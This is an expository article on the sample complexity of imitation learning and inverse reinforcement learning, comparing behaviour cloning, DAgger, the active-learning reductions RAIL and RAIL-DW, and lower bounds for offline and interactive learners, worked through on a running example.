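# Sample complexity of active inverse reinforcement learning and interactive imitation

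## Learning from an expert: the problem and the kinds of access

Imitation learning is the problem of learning to act by copying an expert instead of by trial and error. The expert may be a human driver, a pilot, or a good planning program that is too slow to run every time. The approach suits tasks that people can easily demonstrate but struggle to specify with a reward function, the numerical score that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give robotic grasping as an example of such a task, and mention self-driving cars, helicopter flight and text generation among the applications. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same expert behaviour but looks for the reward that would explain it.

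In inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning, the expert's time is usually the scarce resource. A learner can work from a fixed set of demonstrations, or it can choose the situations in which to ask the expert what to do. Some theorems show that choosing greatly reduces how much the learner needs from the expert, and others show no reduction. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the quantities measured and the assumptions made.

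### The decision process

The standard setting is a Markov decision process that runs in episodes. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over first states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step also has a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only states and expert actions.

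A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice there; a stochastic one draws from a distribution. A policy may also use one rule throughout the episode (a stationary policy) or a different rule at each step, which sounds like bookkeeping but turns out to matter for how many demonstrations a learner needs. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode,

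J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ],

where the actions come from π. If π* is the expert's policy and π̂ the learner's, the suboptimality of the learner is J(π*) − J(π̂). With rewards in this range it can be as large as H. Foster and colleagues let π* be any policy at all, good or bad, so "expert" need not mean "optimal".

Every policy π also induces a distribution over states at each step, which describes how often each state occurs at that step over many runs. Averaging these distributions over the H steps gives d_π, the overall mix of states that π visits. Two policies that choose different actions in just one early state can visit almost entirely different states afterwards. A policy's actions affect the states it sees next, whereas a classifier's predictions in ordinary supervised learning don't affect its next input.

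Since the reward is hidden, the learner cannot measure its own value. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) therefore look for guarantees that hold under any cost function, based on how well the learner mimics the expert. The usual proxy is the fraction of states where the two choose different actions.

The running example is a process with 100 states, 4 actions, horizon H = 50, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a target suboptimality of 1. The expert can earn at most 50 per episode, and the learner may earn up to 1 less than the expert. Bounds evaluated on this example omit constants and logarithms, so the results are order-of-magnitude estimates, too rough for planning data collection.

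### What sample complexity measures

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of samples that suffices, or is necessary, to bring suboptimality below a target ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Some theorems bound the average suboptimality instead, without δ. A sample can be a trajectory (one full episode of states and expert actions), a label (the expert's action at a single state) or a step in the environment. Converting between these units requires care. One trajectory in the running example contains 50 labels, but they depend on each other because they come from the same episode, so they may carry much less information than 50 labels from separate episodes.

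An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm succeeds with a certain number of samples on every process in some class. A minimax lower bound guarantees that every learner needs at least a certain number of samples for some process and expert in the class, though the hard process may differ between learners. Such a lower bound describes the worst case, and a particular environment can be far easier. It also applies only to its class, so adding an assumption about the environment or the expert may rule out the hard cases.

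A lower bound that applies to only one algorithm is weaker than one that applies to all algorithms, but people sometimes read the first kind as the second. A proof in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) illustrates the difference. It starts with a small process on which one family of learners fails, though other learners could succeed on it by memorising a single expert action at the start state. The proof therefore uses many copies of the process, each with its own unknown correct answer, and the resulting bound holds for every offline algorithm, meaning every algorithm that works from a fixed set of expert trajectories.

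### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) still describes it as the dominant way to learn from demonstrations.

1. The expert runs N episodes, and the learner records every state together with the expert's action there.
2. The designer fixes a class of candidate policies, which might be lookup tables, linear classifiers or neural networks.
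3. A supervised learning algorithm searches the class for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. The simplest criterion counts disagreements. Another, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses, picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.
4. The learner runs that policy, with no further contact with the expert.

Most analyses assume realizability, meaning that the class in step 2 contains the expert's policy. With few states and a full lookup table, the search is trivial. The learner copies the expert's action in states where it has seen one and chooses arbitrarily elsewhere.

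A cloned policy is trained on states from the expert's distribution but runs on states from its own. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound as a result. If the cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, its suboptimality over a horizon of H steps is at most εH². Here ε is the error rate per step, not the target suboptimality.

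In one expert episode, the clone would act differently from the expert in εH states on average, so the chance of even one disagreement is at most εH. If there is none, the clone's episode is the same as the expert's and it loses no reward. If there is one, the clone may drift into states the expert never visited, where it has no data to learn from, and in the worst case it loses all the remaining reward, which is at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most εH × H = εH².

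*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same idea as a sum. If the learner errs with constant probability ε at each step, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if it never recovers, it loses H − t + 1 points. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most the smaller of H and εH², up to a constant. In the running example, a 1% error rate produces an expected loss of about 11 points out of 50, compared with half a point for 50 unconnected decisions with the same error rate. For the classical bound to guarantee a suboptimality of 1, the clone can err at no more than one state in 2,500, whereas one in 50 would be enough if errors did not compound.

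A clone can lose as much as the bound allows. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, uses a process called Cliff, in which the expert walks along a line of states and any wrong step leads to a state with no way out. If the clone errs at the first step with probability εH and never again, its average error rate is still ε. With ε = 1% and H = 50, it has a 50% chance of losing all 50 points, so its expected loss is 25, which is exactly εH².

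Mistakes can compound even without a cliff. Ross and colleagues recount an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. Its error rate is ε when it receives the correct previous item, but at test time it has to use its own last output. With ε at 1% and 50 items, their formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes, compared with 0.5 if the program always received the correct previous item.

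The argument converts an error rate into lost reward, but it does not establish how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning has zero suboptimality after a single expert trajectory on the example Ross and Bagnell built to show the quadratic loss. The example concerns a hypothetical policy that errs with probability ε, and cloning would not return that policy. It is therefore a lower bound of the weaker kind, and whether quadratic growth is unavoidable for every learner needs a separate proof.

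### DAgger

Swamy presents Cliff alongside a second small process, Loop, which goes back to Ross and colleagues. The aim in Loop is to stay in one particular state, where the expert spends its time. A learner that makes a mistake can land in a neighbouring state that appears in no demonstration, and may keep making mistakes there until the episode ends, even though one correct action would bring it back. One expert label at that state would fix the policy, but no number of ordinary demonstrations would supply it, because the expert never goes there.

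DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects such labels. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. The expert demonstrates some episodes and the learner clones them to get a first policy.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken. The expert isn't in control of the episode and only annotates it.
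4. The learner adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and retrains on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the learner keeps whichever policy does best on validation data.

Optionally, the expert takes over some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. Early policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies never visit, so labels there are largely wasted. Ross and colleagues report that the plain version, with the expert in control only in the first round, often works best in practice.

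Their analysis treats each round as a step of online learning. Retraining on all the past data is a known online learning strategy, and its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. This gives a policy with a low error rate on the states it reaches itself, an error rate that behaviour cloning does not control. How much reward a remaining error loses depends on the environment's recoverability μ, the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. This is small in Loop but close to H on the cliff, where labels collected at the bottom are useless.

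### Kinds of access

Cloning and DAgger are two points on a longer scale. The table runs roughly from the weakest kind of access to the strongest.

| Access | What the learner gets | What the expert pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trajectories | N complete episodes, recorded in advance | H actions per episode, then nothing |
| Labels on the learner's own rollouts | The expert's action at every state the learner's policy reaches | H labels per episode, and being on call throughout training |
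| Chosen labels | The expert's action at those reached states the learner asks about | One label per question |
| Simulator | Sampled episodes of any policy, without rewards | Nothing extra |
| Known dynamics | The exact transition probabilities | Nothing extra |
| Generative model | A sampled next state and an expert action, for any state and action | One label per call, perhaps at states no real episode contains |

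Labels on rollouts are at least as powerful as fixed trajectories because, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, a learner that just carries out the expert's answers reproduces an expert trajectory. They call this setting "active". Elsewhere the word often implies that the learner is selective about its questions, and "active imitation" is used here only in that narrower sense.

Selective querying matters when the expert is a person. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, object that DAgger and its relatives query too aggressively to be practical with human experts. Full demonstrations can be just as impractical, for example when someone must control several game characters at once in real time. They count queries in single labels, and count a trajectory as one label per step. But a learner that is free to query any state can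 also waste queries. If it is learning to balance a bicycle and queries wherever it is most uncertain, it will query states where the bicycle can no longer be kept from falling and every answer is equally useless.

A simulator in their sense takes a policy and returns the states it passes through. The learner can use it to practise and to find out which states are worth asking the expert about, without using any of the expert's time. If the dynamics are known, the learner can also compute d_π for any policy without sampling, at least in principle, then compare it with the states in the demonstrations and plan how to get closer to them. Rajaraman and colleagues see the known-dynamics setting as a model of robotics problems with accurate simulators.

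The ranking is only rough because neither of these reveals anything new about the expert, and access to the environment is a separate resource from access to the expert. Swamy sorts algorithms by these two requirements: behaviour cloning needs neither beyond its data, DAgger needs both, and a third group, which includes many inverse reinforcement learning methods, needs the environment but does not query the expert after the demonstrations. The generative model comes last because it lets the learner ask about a state without first reaching it. As a source of information about the environment alone, it is weaker than known dynamics because it gives samples rather than probabilities.

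In the running example, a stationary deterministic expert can be written as a table of 100 entries. A learner with a generative model could get the whole table with 100 labels. Two trajectories contain the same number of expert actions but might keep repeating the same dozen states. However, most of the 100 states may never come up in a real episode, and labels for those states would not help the learner.

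### A policy for this environment, or a reward for others

So far, the aim has been a policy that performs well in the environment where the expert acted, with success measured by suboptimality. Inverse reinforcement learning can instead aim for a reward function that stays useful when the environment changes. In Swamy's maze, the reward only has to encode where the goal is, while the action values have to reflect the distance to the goal from every position. If a corridor is walled off, the copied policy may walk into the wall. The reward still marks the goal, so a planning algorithm with the new map can find another route.

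A drawback of inverse reinforcement learning is that the expert's behaviour does not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert, and many nontrivial rewards also fit the same behaviour. Theorists therefore often try to recover the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal, instead of a single reward.

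Many methods with "inverse" in their name are ultimately meant to find a policy. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* presents it, alternates between adjusting a reward and planning with it to find a policy that performs as well as the expert under the true cost function. Swamy notes that one of his algorithms never recovers a reward function, which might hurt transfer to other settings but saves a lot of computation.

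The two goals also differ in what they require of the expert. Copying a policy makes sense even if the policy is mediocre, but inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to it, typically that the expert is optimal. If a human demonstrator falls short of that, the inferred reward may encode the person's mistakes as preferences.

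## Reducing active imitation to ordinary active learning

Judah and colleagues reduce active imitation to a series of ordinary classification problems and give each one to an existing active learning algorithm, so any reduction in the number of labels needed carries over to imitation. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) later restated the theorems more carefully and added a test domain.

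Both versions count single labels and give the learner free use of a simulator. The expert is deterministic, and the main theorems assume realizability.

### Active learning from independent samples

In ordinary classification, points arrive independently from one fixed distribution. Let η be the error rate, the probability that the learner's classifier gets a new point wrong (ε remains the target suboptimality). A passive learner receives labels for random points. An active learner gets a large pool of unlabelled points and chooses which labels to request, and only those requests count towards its total. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, gives web pages as an example, because collecting them is easy but a person has to read each one to classify it.

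In the standard case, points lie on a line and an unknown threshold separates the two labels. A passive learner needs about 1/η labels to reach error rate η, because a random point rarely falls close enough to the threshold to be informative. An active learner can sort its pool of m points and ask for the label of the middle one. The answer shows which half contains the threshold, and the learner repeats the process on that half until the threshold lies between two neighbouring points. It can then infer the remaining labels. By Hanneke's count, log₂(m) + 1 labels produce the same classifier as labelling all m points. For an error rate of 1 in 2,500, that is about a dozen labels instead of a few thousand.

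Few problems are this favourable. Suppose the expert takes one action almost everywhere and another only in a narrow band of states. If the band has probability η, it could lie in any of about 1/η non-overlapping places, and each label outside it rules out only one of them. The learner can't use binary search until it finds the band, which takes about as many labels as passive learning would.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures this difficulty with the star number. This is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains one classifier and, for each point, another classifier that disagrees with it on that point but agrees with it on the rest of the set. For thresholds the star number is 2, because moving the cut far enough to change a distant point's label also changes the labels of the points in between. For intervals it is infinite,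 since a tiny interval can cover any single point and miss all the others. If the intervals must have width at least w on a line of length 1, the star number drops to about 2/w.

In the realizable case, Hanneke and Yang prove that the number of labels needed grows with log(1/η) if the star number is finite, but is at least order 1/η in the worst case if it is infinite, which is essentially the passive rate. Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, illustrate this with points along a convex curve, where a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. They also show that in two dimensions a logarithmic number of labels is enough if the learner may query any point in the plane, including points outside its pool. Such queries don't help for intervals. A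 simulator doesn't let an imitator query arbitrary states, since it produces only the states that the learner's policies reach.

These results are for the worst target and distribution, and particular cases can require far fewer labels. Active learning regains its exponential savings for linear separators through the origin when the data are uniform on a sphere, as Judah and colleagues note. For an interval of fixed probability w, Hanneke's learner queries random points until one falls inside, then runs a binary search for each end. The first step takes at most about (1/w)·ln(1/η) labels with probability 1 − η. Hanneke also proves that for every class of finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways), active learning eventually beats any given passive algorithm on every nontrivial target.

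However, the learner may be unable to verify that it has succeeded. If the interval is empty, guessing "no interval" is exactly right, but a modest number of labels cannot confirm it. This matters for imitation by reduction because Judah and colleagues call their active learner with a required error rate, so the learner needs a way to determine when to stop.

### The cost of an unlabelled state

The obvious way to use active learning here, replacing the passive classifier in behaviour cloning with an active one, requires expert labels just to build the pool of unlabelled states. The pool would consist of states that the expert visits, and the learner can find these only by running the expert, which means asking for an action at every step. Obtaining an unlabelled state from step t therefore takes about t labels.

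For the threshold above, binary search needs about a dozen labels but also a pool of about 2,500 states. When H = 50, each state can take up to 50 labels to generate, so filling the pool could take 125,000 labels before the search starts. The pool usually has to be about as large as a passive learner's data set, so active learning no longer reduces the number of labels needed.

Judah and colleagues take the pool of states from the learner's own policies, which can be run in the simulator without querying the expert. They then have to show that a policy trained on those states also does well compared with the expert. Assuming a convenient distribution instead, such as a uniform one over all states, would waste questions on states where the bicycle is already falling.

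### Active forward training

Their first reduction modifies forward training, an algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that learns a separate policy for each step, in order. The learner trains the policy for step 1 on start states. To train the policy for step t, it runs the t − 1 policies it already has and collects the states where they end up. Judah and colleagues replace the passive classifier at each step with an active one, which queries the expert about a few of the collected states.

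Each policy thus trains on the same states it will face later. If each policy's error rate on those states is at most η, the suboptimality is at most ηH², by the same argument as for behaviour cloning. If the expert could recover from a mistake with little loss of reward, the bound falls to order ηH.

To guarantee a suboptimality of ε, the learner sets η to ε/H² and gives each of the H calls a failure probability of δ/H, so that all of them succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. If the active learner needs N_a(η, δ) labels per call and the passive learner needs N_p(η, δ), active forward training uses H·N_a(ε/H², δ/H) labels in total and the corresponding passive method uses H·N_p(ε/H², δ/H).

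The active method does no worse than the passive one in this comparison if its classifier never queries more labels than a passive classifier. One such classifier, by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, goes through random points and queries a label only when two candidate classifiers that fit all the earlier labels disagree about the next point.

The drawback is the number of policies. An episode of 5,000 steps, as in one of the experiments below, would need 5,000 classifiers, and the resulting policy couldn't run for more than 5,000 steps.

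### RAIL

RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning) produces a single stationary policy. It starts from an arbitrary policy and runs for H rounds. In each round, the simulator runs the latest policy, and the active learner uses the states from all H steps as its pool and trains a new policy with error rate at most η on that pool. RAIL outputs the last policy.

At first, the pool's states may be very different from the expert's, except for the start states, which don't depend on the policy. After one round, the learner mostly agrees with the expert on the first action, so its second states mostly match the expert's too. Correct behaviour spreads forward by about one step per round.

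The proof tracks P_t(π), the probability that policy π would choose the same action as the expert at each of the first t steps of an expert episode. It uses two lemmas.

The first lemma uses a policy's agreement with the expert to bound its lost reward. If P_H(π) is at least 1 − α, the suboptimality of π is at most αH. This holds because π and the expert earn the same reward on every episode where they agree throughout. The other episodes have total probability at most α, and π loses at most H in reward on each.

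The second lemma covers one round. Let π be the old policy and π̂ the new one, with error rate at most η on the states that π visits. Then

P_{t+1}(π̂) ≥ P_t(π) − Hη.

To prove the lemma, Judah and colleagues imagine an altered process in which every action has the effect that π's action would have, so every policy visits the same states as π. Since η is an average over H steps, the error rates at each step add up to at most Hη, which also bounds the probability that π̂ disagrees with the expert anywhere in the first t + 1 steps. If π agrees with the expert for t steps, the real and altered processes produce the same first t + 1 states. So π̂ can fail in the real process only if π had already failed or π̂ errs in the altered process, and adding these two probabilities gives the bound.

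Each round therefore extends the agreement by one step and reduces its probability by at most Hη. After H rounds, P_H is at least 1 − H²η, and by the first lemma the suboptimality is at most ηH³. Forward training loses only η per step because it controls the error at each step separately. RAIL can lose Hη because it controls only the average error across steps, and in the worst case all the error falls on a single step.

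### Counting the labels

RAIL has to set η to ε/H³, so it uses H·N_a(ε/H³, δ/H) labels. For a stationary policy, passive learning uses H·N_p(ε/H², δ) labels, because each independent sample from the expert's states can require up to H labels. The last column of the table applies these formulas to a threshold class on a continuous line of states with two actions, using the horizon and target from the running example.

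| Method | Policy | Suboptimality at error rate η | Labels for target ε | H = 50, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive cloning | One for all steps | ηH² | H·N_p(ε/H², δ) | 125,000 |
| Active forward training | One per step | ηH² | H·N_a(ε/H², δ/H) | 560 |
| RAIL | One for all steps | ηH³ | H·N_a(ε/H³, δ/H) | 850 |
| RAIL if active learning saves nothing | One for all steps | ηH³ | H·N_p(ε/H³, δ/H) | 6,250,000 |

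The stricter accuracy requirement adds few labels for RAIL when the label count grows logarithmically, since log₂(125,000) is about 17 and log₂(2,500) is about 11. Without logarithmic growth, RAIL can need H times as many labels as passive cloning. Judah and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm for stationary policies can match the exponential savings in good cases and never do worse than passive imitation in bad ones.

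The 2012 paper misprints the passive label count in the realizable case as H·O(log(H²/ε)), although it states earlier that N_p is of order 1/η. By the printed formula, passive cloning would need about 560 labels in the example, fewer than RAIL. The journal version has O(H³/ε), which agrees with N_p and gives the 125,000 in the table.

The 2014 journal version also corrects the treatment of N_a, which in 2012 was a single number that held for every distribution. By Hanneke and Yang's theorem, such a number can be logarithmic only for classes with a finite star number, which excludes linear classifiers with two or more features. The journal version lets N_a depend on the distribution and replaces H·N_a with a sum over the rounds. The savings are then exponential if each round's states have a finite disagreement coefficient, which measures how much of the space near-correct classifiers disagree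 about, relative to their error. But those states come from policies that don't exist until the algorithm runs, so the condition generally can't be checked beforehand.

The gap of more than a hundredfold is also between two upper bounds. Judah and colleagues compared RAIL with the best passive guarantee they knew of, and later analyses of behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss shrink the gap considerably.

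### When the class does not contain the expert's policy

Without realizability, RAIL's bound becomes (ε* + η)H³, where ε* is a worst-case error. For each policy π in the class, some policy in the class has the lowest error rate on the states π visits, and ε* is the largest of these lowest error rates. Because the maximum includes all the bad policies that RAIL might pass through during training, ε* can be large even if some policy in the class imitates the expert almost perfectly on the states the expert visits. In the running example, an ε* of 1 in 2,500 is enough to raise the bound to 50, the most an episode can lose.

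Labels are also harder to save in this case. Let ν be the error rate of the best classifier in the class. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound contains a term of order ν²/η², so an exponential saving is possible only while ν is small compared with η. In the running example RAIL needs an η of 1 in 125,000, so ν would have to be well below that. Hanneke later proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every class, the leading term in the number of labels is smaller for active learning than for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν.

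This saving applies to active learning in general, but RAIL's stricter accuracy requirement can cancel it. Passive learning needs order ν/η² labels here. Passive cloning requires η = ε/H² and RAIL requires η = ε/H³, so RAIL's leading term is smaller only if ν is below about 1/H², which is again 1 in 2,500 for H = 50.

### RAIL-DW and the experiments

RAIL throws away its labels after every round and spends as much on the early, unrealistic pools as on the later ones. For their experiments, Judah and colleagues built a more economical version called RAIL-DW, for "density-weighted". It keeps all its labels and asks one question per round:

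1. Draw five random resamples of the labels collected so far and train a policy on each.
2. Run the five policies in the simulator and pool the states they visit.
3. Estimate how densely the pool covers the area around each state, and measure how much a committee of five policies, trained in the same way, disagrees about the action there.
4. Multiply the two numbers, ask the expert about the state with the highest product, and add the answer to the data.

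Choosing queries by disagreement alone would favour strange states that only a failing policy reaches. The density factor favours states that several plausible policies reach. The journal version uses essentially the same design under the name RAIL-DA, for "data aggregation". Neither variant has a guarantee, because the analysis does not hold when labels are kept.

In cart-pole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 5,000 steps. RAIL-DW matched the expert after 30 to 35 labels, while the passive learner needed about 100 to come close. The expert's choice is nearly a threshold on the pole's angular velocity, switching at zero, and RAIL-DW needs fewer labels because its questions cluster around that threshold, as a plot in the journal version shows.

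The passive learner asks for a label at every step from the start of an episode, so its 100 labels cover only the first 2% of one episode and many are nearly duplicates. Both results are also far from the theory, since the threshold formulas give about 184,000 labels for RAIL and 125 billion for passive cloning with H = 5,000 and a target of 1. The experiment supports the idea of asking near the boundary, but it can't confirm how the bounds grow with H.

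Bicycle balancing is harder, with nine state variables, five actions and many states in which the bicycle has fallen or can't avoid falling. RAIL-DW again did best. The journal version also varied the number of questions per round. With one question per round and all labels kept, the learner reached expert performance after just over 50 labels. With 100 per round, it used the first 100 on states visited by policies that crash early, and its performance got worse. Variants that discarded their labels, as RAIL does in the theorem, did worse still.

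In the strategy game Wargus, the learner controls one of five units in a battle against five enemies, training on 5 maps and testing on 16 others. The passive learner improved over about its first 10 labels (20 in the journal version), then stalled because its labels were coming from an uninformative stretch of the expert's episode. RAIL-DW kept improving, as did another method that queries during execution whenever its confidence is low, though on cart-pole and NETtalk that method stopped querying too early.

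The NETtalk experiment treats pronunciation as an imitation problem. The learner assigns one of five stress labels to each letter of a word in order, based partly on its previous predictions. RAIL-DW was the most accurate on this task too.

Judah and colleagues also tested two learners that treat all states as equally likely. One queried states at random, and the other queried states where a committee disagreed most. Both did badly on cart-pole and the bicycle, and on the bicycle almost all their queries were about states where no action could prevent a fall. They did quite well on NETtalk. The journal version added a driving task in which a car weaves through motorway traffic. There, both beat the passive learner, and the committee version performed about as well as RAIL-DA. In traffic, learning the right action in an unusual state still helps the learner act in the usual ones. Ignoring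 the state distribution therefore hurts performance mainly in tasks with many states from which no action can recover.

The experts in these experiments were hand-coded or trained programs and, for NETtalk, a labelled word list. The experiments therefore measure how many labels the learner needs, but not how much effort people would save. Judah and colleagues concede that treating every question as equal effort is too simple, since a person may find a set of related situations easier to judge than scattered ones. They also suggest letting the expert reject a question as bad, for instance when the bicycle is already falling, and teaching the learner to avoid such states.

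## Counting demonstrations in finite environments

RAIL's advantage over passive cloning is a gap between two upper bounds. Determining how much interaction can save requires a lower bound that holds for every learner. Rajaraman and colleagues proved one in 2020 for environments with finitely many states, where a policy is a lookup table.

They count whole episodes. An offline learner gets N expert trajectories, while an interactive learner runs N episodes of its own, with a label available at every state. Neither learner knows the transition probabilities. The expert may use a different policy at every step, so the table needs an entry for each pair of a state and a step. If |S| is the number of states, the table has |S|H entries, or 5,000 in the running example.

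### What behaviour cloning guarantees

If the expert is deterministic, observing it once in a state at step t shows which action it always takes there at that step. A cloned policy can therefore be wrong at step t only in states that no trajectory visited at that step. A state that the expert visits at step t with probability p is absent from all N trajectories with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error rate. This bound is small for common states, which the data almost always include, and for extremely rare states, which the expert seldom visits. It is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is at most 4/(9N).

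Summing over the states gives an error rate of at most 4|S|/(9N). Ross and Bagnell's εH² argument turns this into an expected suboptimality of order |S|H²/N. In the running example, reaching a suboptimality of 1 takes 100 × 2,500 = 250,000 trajectories, which contain 12.5 million expert actions, to fill in a table with 5,000 entries.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound of order |S|H² log(N)/N for a learner that copies the expert's observed action frequencies. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, |A|, even when the expert is stochastic. Their proof avoids first bounding the error in each estimated action distribution. That step would give a rate no better than √(|A|/N), even with a single state, because estimating a distribution over many actions takes many samples.

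The proof replaces this learner with one that repeats the action taken in the first trajectory to visit the current state. The two learners earn the same reward on average over data sets. The repeated action is a random draw from the expert's policy, so on average the learner does as well as the expert until it reaches a state with no data.

### An environment that defeats every learner

The lower bound uses an environment tailored to the number of episodes N:

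1. There is one common state, one bad state, and |S| − 2 rare states. Each rare state has probability 1/(N + 1) at every step.
2. For every pair of a state and a step, the expert's action is an independent random choice among all the actions.
3. Taking the expert's action earns a reward of 1. The next state is then a fresh draw from the same distribution over common and rare states.
4. Any other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state, where no action earns anything or leads out.

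The expert never makes a mistake and earns H. In its trajectories, a given rare state appears at a given step about once on average, and there is about a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. At each step, a new episode therefore has a probability of about |S|/(eN) of reaching a state with no data for that step, where e is the base of natural logarithms.

In a state that no demonstration visited at that step, the learner can only guess, because the expert's action there is independent of its actions in other states and at other steps. A guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|. The chance of meeting such a state in the first half of an episode is of order |S|H/N, and a wrong guess there loses at least H/2, so the expected loss is of order |S|H²/N. This is an average over random experts, so for any given learner, at least one expert causes a loss at least this large.

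Asking questions doesn't help. An interactive learner that always follows the expert's answers only reproduces demonstrations, and one that ever does something else falls into the bad state, where labels are worthless. N interactive episodes can therefore reveal no more than N demonstrations, and in the worst case neither DAgger nor any other interactive method improves on behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor. (Knowing the transition probabilities would help, since an algorithm called MIMIC-MD then lowers H² to H^(3/2).)

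The constants matter somewhat in the running example, which has 100 states, 4 actions and H = 50. A learner there needs about 34,000 trajectories for an expected loss of 1, and the upper bound, with its factor of 4/9, is about 111,000. The figure of 250,000 is therefore too high by a factor of roughly two to seven.

Whether we count episodes or labels matters much more. A selective learner can avoid asking the expert whenever it already has a label for the current state and step, so with a deterministic expert it never needs more than 5,000 labels. It may still need tens of thousands of episodes to reach the right states. The theorem rules out a reduction in episodes but allows a very large reduction in labels.

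### When mistakes can be undone

The bad state is an extreme device, because not even the expert could get out of it. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, asked what changes if the expert can recover. To state recoverability formally, let Q*_t(s, a) be the expected reward from step t onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. The environment is μ-recoverable if, for every state, step and action,

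Q*_t(s, π*_t(s)) − Q*_t(s, a) ≤ μ.

Driving is their example of a recoverable task. If a car drifts towards the edge of its lane and a good driver takes over, the car is soon back on course and the error does little harm. The environment with the bad state resembles the cliff. A wrong first action loses all H points, so μ = H.

With recoverability, an interactive learner can achieve a suboptimality of order μ|S|H/N. Memorising the expert's labels is enough to achieve this rate. The learner plays the expert's action wherever it has a label and guesses elsewhere, and after each episode the expert labels every state on the learner's path. The learner can therefore be wrong about a given state and step only on its first visit, so it makes at most |S|H mistakes over N episodes, whatever it guesses.

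At the end, the learner picks one of its N successive policies at random. In a new episode, this policy makes at most |S|H/N mistakes on average. To calculate any policy's suboptimality, add up how much each mistake on its own path would reduce the expected reward if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Each term is at most μ, which gives the bound. Rajaraman and colleagues use a more gradual learner, which keeps a weight for every action and lowers the weights of the wrong ones after each visit. The bound they prove has an extra factor of log|A|.

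Behaviour cloning achieves the same error rate of order |S|/N, but only on the expert's states, so recoverability alone does not improve its bound. With μ = 1, the running example needs about 5,000 interactive episodes, while cloning needs 250,000 trajectories.

The results from 2020 and 2021 are consistent. Setting μ = H in the new bound gives |S|H²/N, which matches the earlier lower bound for an environment where mistakes are permanent.

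A matching lower bound for interactive learners comes from the same environment with every reward multiplied by μ/H, so that no mistake can reduce the return by more than μ. The bound applies when N is at least |S|H. But with μ = 1 the expert earns only 1 point per episode, so any policy meets a target suboptimality of 1. The 5,000 episodes are therefore sufficient, but this argument doesn't show that they are necessary. For a target of 0.1, the upper and lower bounds are both about 50,000 episodes.

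### What the offline lower bound assumes

To show that offline learners do worse, Rajaraman and colleagues add one way out of the bad state. At each step, a single action, again chosen independently at random, leads back to the normal states. The expert knows this action but never needs it, so no demonstration contains it. If an interactive learner falls into the bad state, the expert shows it which action to take. An offline learner has to guess at every step, and if there are at least H actions, it has a constant probability of staying in the bad state for the rest of the episode. Its suboptimality is again of order |S|H²/N, although a mistake now loses only 2 points if the expert takes over, one for the wrong action and one for the step spent getting out.

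The running example has only 4 actions, so this theorem doesn't cover it. A guess succeeds one time in four, and a fall loses about 5 points instead of about 25. Repeating the calculation with the exit in place shows only that an offline learner needs about 6,000 trajectories. The interactive guarantee for the same environment is 10,000 episodes, because μ is 2. The fiftyfold gap between 5,000 and 250,000 is therefore a gap between two guarantees, and it could be much smaller for the best offline learner with four actions.

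The gap also depends on the expert using a separate policy at every step, because N trajectories then provide only N examples of each step's policy. If the expert used one policy for the whole episode, the same trajectories would provide NH examples of it, and each rare state would appear about 50 times instead of once. For some states to be missing from the data, they would have to be H times rarer, and the loss would fall to order |S|H/N.

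Rajaraman and colleagues prove a version of this for large state spaces, where the expert's choice is a linear function of d known features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the offline bound is dH²/N when each step has its own parameters and dH/N when the steps share them.

Recoverability is a demanding condition in its own way, since one irreversible action in one obscure state is enough to make μ large. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that it often fails in risk-sensitive environments. In their method, AdapMen, the expert takes control whenever the learner's next action would lose more than a threshold p, and the learner trains on those steps. If the expert has to step in on a fraction q of all steps, the suboptimality is of order

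pH + q|S|H²/N.

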